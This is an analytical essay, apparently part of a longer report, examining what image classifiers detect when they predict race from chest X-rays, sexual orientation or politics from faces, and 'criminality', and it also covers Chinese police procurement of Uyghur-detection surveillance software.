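Burns and colleagues then used X-rays from a single scanner model and held the voltage and exposure constant. The AUC for full images was still 0.99. Differences in scanner model, voltage or exposure therefore can't be necessary for predicting race.

The direction of the X-ray beam may also matter. The beam enters through the chest in a front-to-back X-ray and through the back in a back-to-front one. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that patients who get the back-to-front view are generally in better health. If one racial group more often arrives at the hospital seriously ill, the view will help predict race.

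*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that technical factors such as the X-ray view are major contributors to race prediction. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' result, because a network can use the view when it is informative and still predict race from other signals when it is not.

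### Hospital and patient mix

Learning one hospital's habits, such as sending one group of patients to a particular clinic, can't fully explain how networks predicted recorded race from chest X-rays, because networks trained on one hospital's images also worked on images from two others. Differences between machines don't explain much either, because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment also performed well.

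Race was harder to predict from heart ultrasound than from X-rays. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy and colleagues (2022) trained models on ultrasound videos that predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. The models' predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. Duffy and colleagues attribute the race predictions to the models' reliance on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

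In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in chest X-rays by changing the mix of ages and sexes in each racial group of the test set. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 when they skewed sex and to 0.85 when they skewed age. They conclude that race prediction may depend mainly on such characteristics. Their results support the weaker conclusion that age and sex contribute, because an AUC of 0.85 under the most extreme skew is still high.

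In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to describe how X-rays that a classifier had confidently labeled White differed from those it had labeled Asian. The differences included the position of tubes and implanted devices, and the Asian group's X-rays looked normal more often. They take this as evidence that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the system's top answer was right in 47% of cases on a test with known answers. A system that describes images in radiologists' terms would also probably miss a signal that radiologists can't see, and the classifier may not have used the differences the system found.

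None of the proposed explanations accounts for an AUC of 0.98 on its own. The networks most likely combine many weak signals, some from the body and some from medical care, but nobody has shown how much each contributes.

### Does this make race biological?

Some people may take the accuracy of these networks as proof that race is biological. Their argument could be set out like this:

1. A network can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.
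2. An X-ray shows only the patient's body.
3. Therefore, patients' bodies differ by race.
4. Therefore, race is a biological category.

The opening premise is true if "race" means the race in the patient's record. An X-ray image also reflects the machine, the patient's position and any tubes that doctors have inserted, so the claim that it shows only the body is false. The experiments therefore do not show that the networks rely on bodily differences, although some such differences exist.

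The decisive failure is the final step. Even if the networks used only anatomy, it would not follow that race is a biological category, because socially defined groups can also differ physically. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms distinguished American from Chinese patients by their chest X-rays. Nationality is a legal status, and this result does not show that it is biological. American racial categories have long sorted people partly by ancestry and appearance, and the resulting groups have had different living conditions and medical care. We should therefore expect average physical differences between them even if people invented the categories.

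Researchers supplied the three race labels, so the networks did not derive the groups from the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues also point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

The networks accurately predict patients' recorded race, including in hospitals that supplied none of their training images. This is consistent with race being a social construct, and critics of racial categories can accept it because their claim is about what the label means. The recorded labels are also patients' own answers, unlike the labels used to measure the accuracy of FairFace's race classifier.

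### Do patients get worse diagnoses?

Neural networks built to find disease in X-rays may pick up a patient's race and use it. This is more of a concern than software designed to predict race, which hospitals rarely need because they can ask the patient. Radiologists could not easily notice the problem, since they can't tell a patient's race from the image. It could affect many devices. MIT reports that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 671 AI-enabled devices for use in radiology.

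In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients more often, meaning that they falsely called sick patients healthy. The same was true for women, younger people and patients insured by Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes.

Gichoya and colleagues connect these errors to their own finding, writing that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". Their experiments don't show this, because they measured whether networks could predict race, not whether diagnostic models used information about race. Banerjee and colleagues came closer by testing a network trained only to detect disease. They froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal values. The AUC was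 0.80 to 0.86, so the network had encoded information about race, though it may not have used that information to make diagnoses.

Sutariya and Petersen repeated this kind of test using only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and the AUC for race was just 0.64. They also report that when Ben Glocker and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and disease, gaps in diagnostic performance between races tended to disappear. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's X-rays, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Cropping didn't affect race prediction at the original hospital, so it is at best a partial remedy.

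However, Inside Precision Medicine describes a 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and others in which the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. We would expect this correlation if the models used race as a shortcut, but something else, such as how a model was trained, could affect both.

Lotfinia and colleagues examined the unequal errors more closely by testing 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. They found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC for any model at either hospital, meaning the models were about as good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in each racial group. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between racial groups, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other, 54 models did, with a median gap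 of 6 per 100.

This can happen when one group's scores are higher overall. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the score of everyone in one group. The ranking within that group stays the same, and so does its AUC. But at a threshold of 0.5, a healthy patient who would have scored 0.45 now scores 0.55 and gets a false alarm. The group with lower scores has fewer false alarms, but more of its sick patients fall below the threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the group with the fewest false alarms tended to have the most missed diagnoses.

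The same pattern appeared with image-processing networks trained on racially balanced data, and even with an untrained one with random values. The unequal errors can therefore occur without the image-processing network learning to encode race during its training, although an untrained network may still pass on some information about race from the image.

These errors harm patients whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the ranking is equally good in each group, hospitals can adjust thresholds without retraining the model. To set a threshold for each racial group, hospitals would have to use patients' recorded race. Lotter instead set separate thresholds for different X-ray views, which reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis.

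## Predicting sexual orientation from dating-site photographs

Researchers have not isolated what the X-ray networks detect, and a similar uncertainty led to a public dispute over photographs of faces. In September 2017 *The Economist* reported that software could tell gay people from straight people by their dating-profile photographs. Two American gay rights groups, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the research "junk science" in a joint press release, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California. Most academic critics accepted that the software could separate the two sets of photographs, but they disputed whether it detected the shape of people's faces or the way people groom, pose and photograph themselves.

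### 35,326 photographs

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used public profiles from a US dating website. From 130,741 photographs, they kept 35,326 that showed a single face large and clear enough to analyze. These came from 14,776 people, all white and aged 18 to 35, about half of whom were looking for a partner of their own sex. They labeled people by that preference, so a man looking for men counted as gay and a man looking for women as straight. People stated the preference themselves, so the label doesn't rely on a stranger's guess, but it is still a proxy because it records whom someone was looking for on one website.

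Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, both at Stanford University, used VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognize celebrities. It turns a cropped face into 4,096 numbers, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person even if the lighting or hairstyle differs. Wang and Kosinski compressed these numbers and fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each number a weight and combines them into a score. They fitted one formula for men and another for women, and tested each on photographs they had not used to fit it.

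They reported accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the measure used for the X-rays. Here it is the chance that the formula scores a gay person above a straight one. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown the same kind of photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, where guessing would give 0.5. The comparison favors the software because it had learned from thousands of labeled pictures from the same website, while the judges presumably had no such practice.

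Another test used only the positions of points along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. With five photographs, these points gave an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. This result is central to the dispute because the outline of a face is harder to change than a beard.

### Hormones and a warning about privacy

Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that their software rated most likely to belong to gay or straight people. The averaged face for gay men had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the one for straight men. The averaged face for lesbians had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the one for straight women.

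They connected these differences to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that gay men were exposed to too few androgens (male sex hormones) in the womb, and lesbians to too many. Androgens influence the development of both the face and the brain, so the theory predicts that gay men will tend to have more feminine faces and lesbians more masculine ones.

Wang and Kosinski's claims for the theory have varied in strength. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes an early version that said the results gave "strong support" to the theory. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang write only that the results are consistent with the theory, and that the study was not about the origins of sexual orientation. They then use the theory as evidence that the classifier works, because the classifier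 picked up the differences the theory predicts. This is weak evidence if something else, such as camera angle, would produce the same differences.

Kosinski and Wang say that they were "terrified" by the result and published it as a warning, because companies and governments already had the technology and gay people did not know about the risk. In some countries, homosexual acts are punishable by death. The researchers add that they used only free, widely available tools, so the study gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy.

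### Makeup, glasses and selfies

The most detailed criticism is *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and the Princeton psychologist Todorov. They noticed that in the study's average faces, the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the lesbian did not, and the gay man wore glasses. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions to see whether such habits differ by sexual orientation.

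The habits differed by sexual orientation. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Straight men were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. But men in their 40s who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men their age. Fashion would explain this pattern better than hormones, which Wang and Kosinski had suggested as a possible cause of gay men's sparser beards.

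Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to guess women's orientation from the answers. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. This rule was right 63% of the time. Adding six questions, about things like hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%, almost the same as the 71% that VGG-Face achieved from one photograph. Height, a bodily difference, was far less useful. Lesbians in the survey were twice as likely as straight women to be taller than five feet nine, but guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

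The survey shows that grooming is informative enough to explain the software's result for women, but not that the software relied on it. The essay reports no such test for men, for whom the software was more accurate.

Camera angle can explain differences in the outline of the face that grooming can't easily explain. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, all features that Wang and Kosinski considered masculine. The nostrils, which show more from below, were more visible in the average straight man than in the average gay man, and more visible in the average lesbian than in the average straight woman. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men more often photograph themselves from below and straight women from above.

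Among other replies, Kosinski and Wang argue that the network they used, VGG-Face, was originally trained to recognize the same person in different pictures, so it should ignore anything that changes between them. This is only partly true. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by Tom White, who used VGG-Face's output to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and to pick out faces turned to the right without error in 576 images.

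They also reply that the dating photographs were not especially revealing, because human judges did no better on them than judges in earlier studies had done on standardized pictures. They concede that this applies only to what humans can see. They also point out that the software worked on photographs from Facebook. But those photographs came from men who had said they were looking for a man and had liked at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay", and such men may present themselves on Facebook much as they do on a dating site.

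Their best reply is that the cause may not matter. If software can identify gay people from their glasses and beards, it still threatens their privacy, especially since many people choose their style without thinking about what it reveals. This is a good defense of the privacy warning, but making it means giving up the claim about faces.

### Leuner's replication

Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. The table compares the two studies. A dash means that the study did not include the test or that Leuner gives no figure for it.

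| What the software or judge used | Wang and Kosinski, men | Wang and Kosinski, women | Leuner, men | Leuner, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| VGG-Face, three photographs | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Positions of facial points, one photograph | – | – | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Blurred image of 25 pixels, one photograph | – | – | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 | – | – |

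Kosinski and Wang cite Leuner's study as a successful replication, which it is as far as prediction goes. But some of its results differed from the original's in ways that fit poorly with a biological explanation. The software was more accurate for men in the original study and for women in the replication. In the original study, the outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part. In Leuner's, the eyes were the most informative part for women, and the outline was among the least informative for both sexes. If hormones had shaped people's jaws, the outline should have been informative in both studies.

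Leuner also blurred the photographs by shrinking each face to a grid of five by five pixels, which left patches of color and no visible eyes, nose or jaw. A classifier trained on these grids did about as well as one trained on the positions of facial points, so the photographs differed in brightness or color between the groups. Leuner suggests that makeup, complexion, lighting, photo editing, different phones, or the way different websites compress images could explain the difference.

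The last of these deserves more attention than the thesis gives it. All of Leuner's photographs of straight people came from one dating site. More than 90% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for lesbians. Reviewers then drew pictures at random from each category, so the final collection probably had a similar mix. A classifier could have scored well by recognizing the website, much as the pneumonia models in the previous section recognized the hospital. Testing on photographs from the first site alone would have removed this doubt, but the sample would have been much smaller. Wang and Kosinski's photographs all came from one website, so their study does not have this problem.

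Leuner also tested some of the critics' explanations. When equal shares of the gay and straight men had facial hair, the AUC with one photograph was 0.67, almost the same as before. It was also 0.67 when equal shares wore glasses. So neither facial hair nor glasses alone can explain the result for men. Leuner could not test glasses for women, because only 4% of the straight women wore them, compared with 20% of the lesbians.

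Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, but this is a poor test of the selfie explanation because Leuner had already discarded photographs in which the head was tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees. That would have removed the clearest examples.

Finally, Leuner ran three models on portraits of three people who had each posed twice, once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. Each model gave both portraits of a person the same label. Leuner calculates a 1 in 512 chance of all three models being this consistent by luck, but that assumes each label was equally likely to be gay or straight. A model that labelled everyone straight would have been just as consistent, and three people are too few to settle much.

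### Later checks

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*, reports that the way people present themselves in photographs they post can reveal their orientation. Kosinski and Wang list this study too as a successful replication. It supports their warning about privacy, but it also supports the critics, who had argued from the start that self-presentation was revealing people's orientation.

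A more serious challenge concerns the original data. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* presents a reanalysis by an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator. Wang and Kosinski had removed some users at random to balance the groups, which left 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians. The reanalysts shuffled the posted data and repeated the procedure five million times, and always got at least 3,994 gay men and 3,760 lesbians. When they ran the classifier on reshuffled data, every AUC was below 0.57.

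The reanalysts conclude that the original data had not been in random order. Gelman, who had not checked the data or run the code, doubts that this is the only possible explanation. Wang and Kosinski had added some random noise to the posted data to protect people's identities, but they expected this to change the results only slightly. If an error in the reanalysis had separated faces from their labels, that would also produce an AUC close to 0.5. The mismatch in the counts is harder to dismiss, and the researchers need to explain it. Leuner found a clear signal in different photographs, so dating photographs seem likely to contain some information about orientation.

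### Who was in the sample

Wang and Kosinski sampled white Americans who were openly looking for a man or a woman. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society objected that this left out people who aren't white and people who are neither gay nor straight. Wang and Kosinski replied that they had tried to find a more diverse sample, and that their result can still hold for white people. They expect it to hold for other groups too, because similar biological and cultural factors would apply. They have not shown the biological part of this assumption to be true, and the cultural part seems doubtful because fashions in beards and makeup differ between countries.

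The two categories cause a deeper problem, because the study never defines sexual orientation and treats it as a fixed fact about a person (Sandelson, 2018). The term could mean what people call themselves, whom they are attracted to or whom they have sex with, and these don't always agree. In Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' survey, about 6% of people identified as homosexual, but 10% of men and 20% of women were attracted to their own sex. Bjornsdottir (2021) found that observers' guesses from faces correlated with how strongly the people they were judging reported being attracted to women and men, so these guesses can reflect degrees of attraction and not only two groups.

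Kosinski and Wang answer that some of the people they labeled gay or straight may have been bisexual, and that correcting these mistakes would probably have raised the accuracy. That would be true if the mistakes were random. But correcting them by removing bisexual people would only make the task easier. A government that used the software on the public would have to classify bisexual people as either gay or straight.

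Dating-site samples also leave out the people in most danger from such software, gay people who hide their orientation. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, describe "gaydar" as a form of communication. In a hostile society, gay people have used dress, speech and posture to recognize one another without others noticing. A gay man on a dating site wants other men to know that he is gay, and may choose his photograph accordingly. One who hides his orientation tries not to be recognized, so if the software relies on self-presentation, it should work less well on him. Tests on dating profiles can't show how much less.

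Gelman and colleagues argue that stripping away this setting and treating what remains as a more scientific version of the same thing is a fallacy, which they call the fallacy of decontextualized measurement. They still see some value in the classification results, and suggest running the same software on other pairs of groups, such as the users of two straight dating sites or the students of two colleges. If the software could separate the users of two straight dating sites with an AUC of 0.8, the same score for gay and straight men would be much less remarkable.

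### How many of the people flagged would be gay?

Half of the people in Wang and Kosinski's sample were gay. In the general population the base rate, meaning the share of people who belong to the group in question, is much lower. Suppose it is 5%, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 81% (it flags 81% of gay people) and a specificity of 81% (it correctly leaves 81% of straight people unflagged). Among 10,000 people:

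- 500 are gay, and the classifier flags 0.81 × 500 = 405 of them.
- 9,500 are straight, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.19 × 9,500 = 1,805 of them.

The classifier flags 2,210 people, of whom 405 (about 18%) are gay. Most of the people it flags are straight because there are many more straight people for it to misclassify.

Gelman and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is the base rate, *α* the sensitivity and *β* the specificity, the share of flagged people who are gay is

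*pα* / (*pα* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)).

If 4% of people are gay and software correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, only 27% of the people it flags as gay are gay. Even if it flagged every gay person, it would have to classify nearly 96% of straight people correctly for half of those it flagged to be gay.

The 81% in this example is not the study's AUC of 0.81. An AUC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so it doesn't determine how many people the software would flag or how many of them would be gay. Many combinations of sensitivity and specificity are compatible with the same AUC. For example, if the scores of gay and straight men followed two bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.81, one possible threshold would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% each. If 5% of the men were gay, only about 13% of those flagged at that threshold would be gay.

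Kosinski and Wang blur this difference when they call 0.91 an "accuracy" of 91% and compare it with the 93% that anyone could achieve by calling every man straight. But they make a fair point about thresholds. They consider 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, similar to the one that used five photographs. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay. Of the top 30, 23 are gay, and of the top 10, nine are. Someone who wanted a short list of likely gay men could therefore be right most of the time, but would miss most of the gay men in the group. These figures apply to the public only if the software ranks them as well as it ranked dating profiles, which nobody has shown.

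### Political orientation in standardized photographs

The obvious way to separate faces from self-presentation is to control how people look in the picture. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) later did this for politics in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, using pictures of 591 people recruited at a private university. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewelry and makeup, shaved if necessary and pulled back their hair. They sat upright, faced the camera squarely and relaxed their faces. A questionnaire measured how liberal or conservative they were.

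After adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the participants' answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human raters did almost as well, at 0.21. The software's predictions account for about 5% of the variation in people's politics. If the scores followed bell curves, the software would correctly pick the more liberal of two people about 57% of the time.

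The result is hard to attribute to beards, makeup or selfies, so it is better evidence about faces than anything in the dating-site study, but it does not prove that the cause is innate. Kosinski and colleagues list several ways faces and politics could become linked. Genes or conditions before birth might affect both, people might treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so, and habits such as smiling, drinking or sunbathing might gradually change a face. They nevertheless tell the public that the link involves "inherent facial characteristics", a term that does not fit wrinkles from years of smiling, even though these are hard to remove.

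The adjustment for ethnicity was also crude. Three research assistants labeled each person "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from the pictures. These labels reflect perceived ethnicity and group very different people together. Ancestry could therefore explain part of the correlation, though probably not much, because the labels had almost no relationship with politics in this sample.

The researchers then applied the formula to photographs of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada, and the correlation was about 0.13. This suggests the finding is not limited to one university. But liberal and conservative politicians may look different because their voters prefer different faces, as Kosinski and colleagues say of earlier studies.

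These results don't transfer directly to sexual orientation, and the evidence from controlled pictures of gay and straight people is mixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which human judges did no better than chance under well-controlled conditions. In another study they cite, judges recognized gay men 58% of the time from Facebook pictures that the men had posted themselves, but only 52% of the time from pictures that friends had posted. But Gelman and colleagues describe an experiment by Joshua Tabak and Vivian Zayas, who excluded faces with makeup, glasses or facial hair and cropped out hair. Their student volunteers were right 60% of the time, though expressions could still have helped them. It seems most likely that faces contain a little information about orientation and that posted photographs contain much more, most of it from self-presentation.

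### A "criminality" classifier

Some researchers have claimed to recognize criminals by their faces. Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported an accuracy of 97%, and Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported 89.51%. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) explains how software can reach such accuracy without learning anything about crime.

Hashemi and Hall took all their "criminal" faces from a NIST collection of police mugshots and their "non-criminal" faces from five other collections. The mugshots were printed photographs digitized with one camera model, while the others were digital pictures of live people from various cameras. The two groups also used different file formats, and the researchers had converted only the non-criminal pictures from color to gray. Any of these differences would let a network separate the groups perfectly. Wu and Zhang used ordinary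 identity photographs for both groups, but the police had supplied or published the criminals' pictures and the others came from elsewhere on the internet.

Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a simple classifier on 1,721 mugshots from the NIST collection and 1,721 faces from a popular research collection. It labeled 95.86% of the test images correctly. But when they gave it 689 faces from a third collection, of people with no known connection to crime, it labeled 63% of them criminal, whereas a classifier that had learned to recognize criminals would have flagged almost none.

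Better photographs would not make it valid to infer criminality from faces, because it is unclear how the photographs should be labeled. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one man: before he thinks of a crime, while he is planning it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. If all five should be labeled "criminal", he must have been born with a criminal's face. If the label should change from one picture to another, his face must have changed when he thought of the crime, committed it or was convicted. The law also varies, so a marijuana user can be a criminal in one American state and not in the next. Mugshots don't provide a reliable label either, because they show only that the police arrested someone.

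Sexual orientation is better defined than criminality, because people can report whom they are attracted to and the answer doesn't depend on the law. Wang and Kosinski also avoided the worst flaw in the criminality studies by taking gay and straight people's photographs from the same website. Leuner's replication did not do this. Bowyer and colleagues proposed that journals reject any study in which the photographs for each label come entirely from a different source, a rule that would have nearly excluded the replication.

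### Is this physiognomy?

Physiognomy, the reading of a person's character from their face, goes back to antiquity, and its proponents have repeatedly borrowed the prestige of newer sciences. In the 19th century, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso measured faces to find "born criminals". Other researchers later discredited his work because he had not used valid comparison groups. Leuner describes how zoologists at Stellenbosch University measured 133 "coloured" men in 1937, in research that helped to mark out "coloured" people as a separate race under apartheid.

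The charge of physiognomy fits the criminality studies very well. Hashemi and Hall named Lombroso as an inspiration, and their choice of comparison group repeated his mistake. The charge fits Wang and Kosinski less well, because finding that two groups of photographs differ is not physiognomy, and neither is warning people about the difference. Their hormonal explanation comes closer, because it treats the face as a sign of an inner nature formed before birth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare it to "sexual inversion", a discredited 19th-century theory of homosexuality. They also report that Kosinski went on to claim that algorithms would soon measure intelligence and criminal inclinations from faces, neither of which the study tested.

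Kosinski has given two answers to the comparison with physiognomy, and they are hard to reconcile. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2021), he said that people who make the comparison are too hasty, because his research is about facial images, which contain many non-biological features, such as self-presentation and image quality. In the *Author Note*, he and Wang write that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that the face displays character to some extent. In the first answer, Kosinski concedes most of what the critics said about the dating photographs. The second is defensible only if "to some extent" means something like the weak correlation in the political study. Physiognomists claimed they could judge an individual's character from the face, and Kosinski and Wang agree that they could not.

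Research on first impressions measures how people judge a face, not whether the judgment is correct, though defenders of face reading sometimes cite it. Alexander Todorov, one of the critics of the dating-site study, builds models of how trustworthy or competent a face looks to most people. Bowyer and colleagues explain that Wu and Zhang took this agreement among observers as a hint that the impressions are true. But a face can look dishonest to everyone and belong to an honest person. Even predicting the impressions is difficult. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive*, trained software on people's ratings of computer-generated faces. The software could predict ratings of faces that researchers had altered to exaggerate a trait, but not of randomly generated ones.

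The software can do harm even if its inferences are invalid. Leuner reports Todorov's worry that merely discussing such methods could encourage repressive governments to try them. Kosinski and Wang think silence would protect nobody, since the tools are already available. Both could be right. A police force that trusted the classifier in the base-rate example would have 2,210 suspects, including 1,805 straight people with no obvious way to prove the software wrong.

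## Ethnicity detection in Chinese surveillance systems

Chinese police have bought software meant to identify Uyghurs from their faces. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people, about 11 million of whom live in China, mainly in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) cites estimates that the authorities held as many as a million members of mostly Muslim minorities in internment camps there. China's government denies this and says it runs training centers to fight extremism.

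*The New York Times* made the software widely known in April 2019. Its reporter Paul Mozur had interviewed five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, procurement documents and advertisements. According to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019), Mozur found that authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had checked whether residents were Uyghur 500,000 times in a month. This is the number of checks, not people, since one person can pass many cameras.

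Much of the other evidence comes from IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) describes it as a niche trade outlet that has broken major stories with large newspapers. IPVM is openly hostile to the companies involved, but it found many of the documents on the companies' own websites.

### What the police ordered

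In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security that listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions of surveillance software. The ministry never published the draft. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by an IPVM employee, describes published standards that recommend detecting "ethnicity" but do not name a group. A supplier of the standards told customers to treat "recommended" as mandatory.

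Buyers were more explicit. Mozur counted almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions that had sought the technology since 2018. IPVM listed 12 government projects that required it, including one in Beijing and one for a court in the southern city of Yulin. These tenders are good evidence of what officials wanted, but they don't show that the software worked or that anyone used it.

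### What each company built, sold and said

A patent or test shows that a company worked on a feature, and a product page shows that it offered the feature to customers. Showing that anyone used the feature requires other evidence. A dash in the table means that IPVM and the news reports give no clear evidence or reply.

| Company | Tested or patented | Offered to customers | Ordered or used | Reply |
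|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | "Minority" detection, shown in 2018 | Camera with Uyghur and Han labels, 2019 | Contract with a "Uyghur" label, 2022 | Removed the function |
| Dahua | – | "Real-time Uyghur warnings" for police, 2019 | – | Deleted a software kit; IPVM called a later reply a lie |
| Megvii | "Uyghur alert" passed a test, 2018 | Listed as a basic function of its system | – | Doesn't design products to label ethnic groups |
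| Huawei | Ran that test with Megvii; applied for a patent, 2018 | – | – | Only a test |
| SenseTime | Patent filing, 2019 | Named by the *Times* as a developer | Software used in Xinjiang, function unclear | Sold its stake in a Xinjiang venture |
| Alibaba | – | Uyghur detection in a cloud guide | – | Admitted developing it |
| Kingsoft | – | Uyghur detection in a cloud guide | – | – |
| Tiandy | – | Software kit with a Uyghur label, 2020 | – | – |

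Mozur also named Yitu and CloudWalk as developers. The Sanmenxia figure is the strongest evidence that officials used a detector, but it doesn't show whose software they were running.

Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, deleted the web page for a camera with minority recognition after IPVM asked about it in November 2019. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that the company later told a Danish newspaper that it had removed the function through a firmware update and that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group". The deleted page, however, had named Uyghurs. Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales* describes a December 2022 contract for 210 Hikvision cameras and Hikvision software that would label people "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur". Hikvision denied wrongdoing, but this contract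 is hard to reconcile with its claim to have removed the function.

The Huawei case is less clear. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) presents a confidential report of a test that ran Megvii's software on Huawei's equipment. Neither company denied that the report was real, according to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*. Huawei said the system had "not seen real-world application", which the test report can't disprove. Huawei also said it does not develop systems that identify people by ethnic group, but this is harder to accept because the company's 2018 patent application describes a system that sorts passers-by into Han (China's majority group) and Uyghur.

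In 2019, SenseTime sold its 51% stake in a "smart policing" venture in Xinjiang. That July, about three months after news of the sale, it filed a patent that described searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard".

### Sanctions and newer evidence

In October 2019 the US government restricted access to American technology for Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and other companies, citing their role in the repression of Uyghurs. Later, the French soccer player Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and the Security Industry Association, a trade group, expelled Dahua in 2021. Bhuiyan reported in *Major camera company can sort people by race* that international companies had refused to do business with Dahua.

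The sanctions did not stop orders for this software. The 2022 Hikvision contract apparently required at least eight graphics processors from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia responded that it could not prevent secondary sales.

In October 2026 the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, published a study of more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the researchers searched for terms that the security agencies use, such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats". The study also names suppliers, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). The study is strong evidence that surveillance of minority regions is extensive, but the 2022 contract is more direct evidence about ethnicity detection because it lists the labels. Human Rights Watch's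 *China* (2026) describes the treatment of Uyghurs over the past decade as crimes against humanity.

### The labels and the claimed accuracy

The companies did not publish how they labeled their training photographs. China assigns every citizen to an official ethnic group and records it on their identity card, so a developer with access to police photographs could have used that record as the label. Otherwise, annotators would have had to judge ethnicity from the faces. Hikvision once advertised jobs labeling images at an armed police camp in Xinjiang's capital and required applicants to be Han. It later denied having a research institute there, and Healy says it is unclear which projects the jobs were for. If Han annotators did label the faces, the classifier would predict who looks Uyghur to Han people.

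The software's labels were crude. Huawei's system had only two, "Han" and "Uyghur", so it would have to mislabel a Tibetan. Tiandy's kit offered "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs", which mixes skin color with ethnicity. Alibaba's guide treated "minority" and "Uyghur" as equivalent. China recognizes 55 minorities, so these companies were clearly not trying to describe ethnicity in general.

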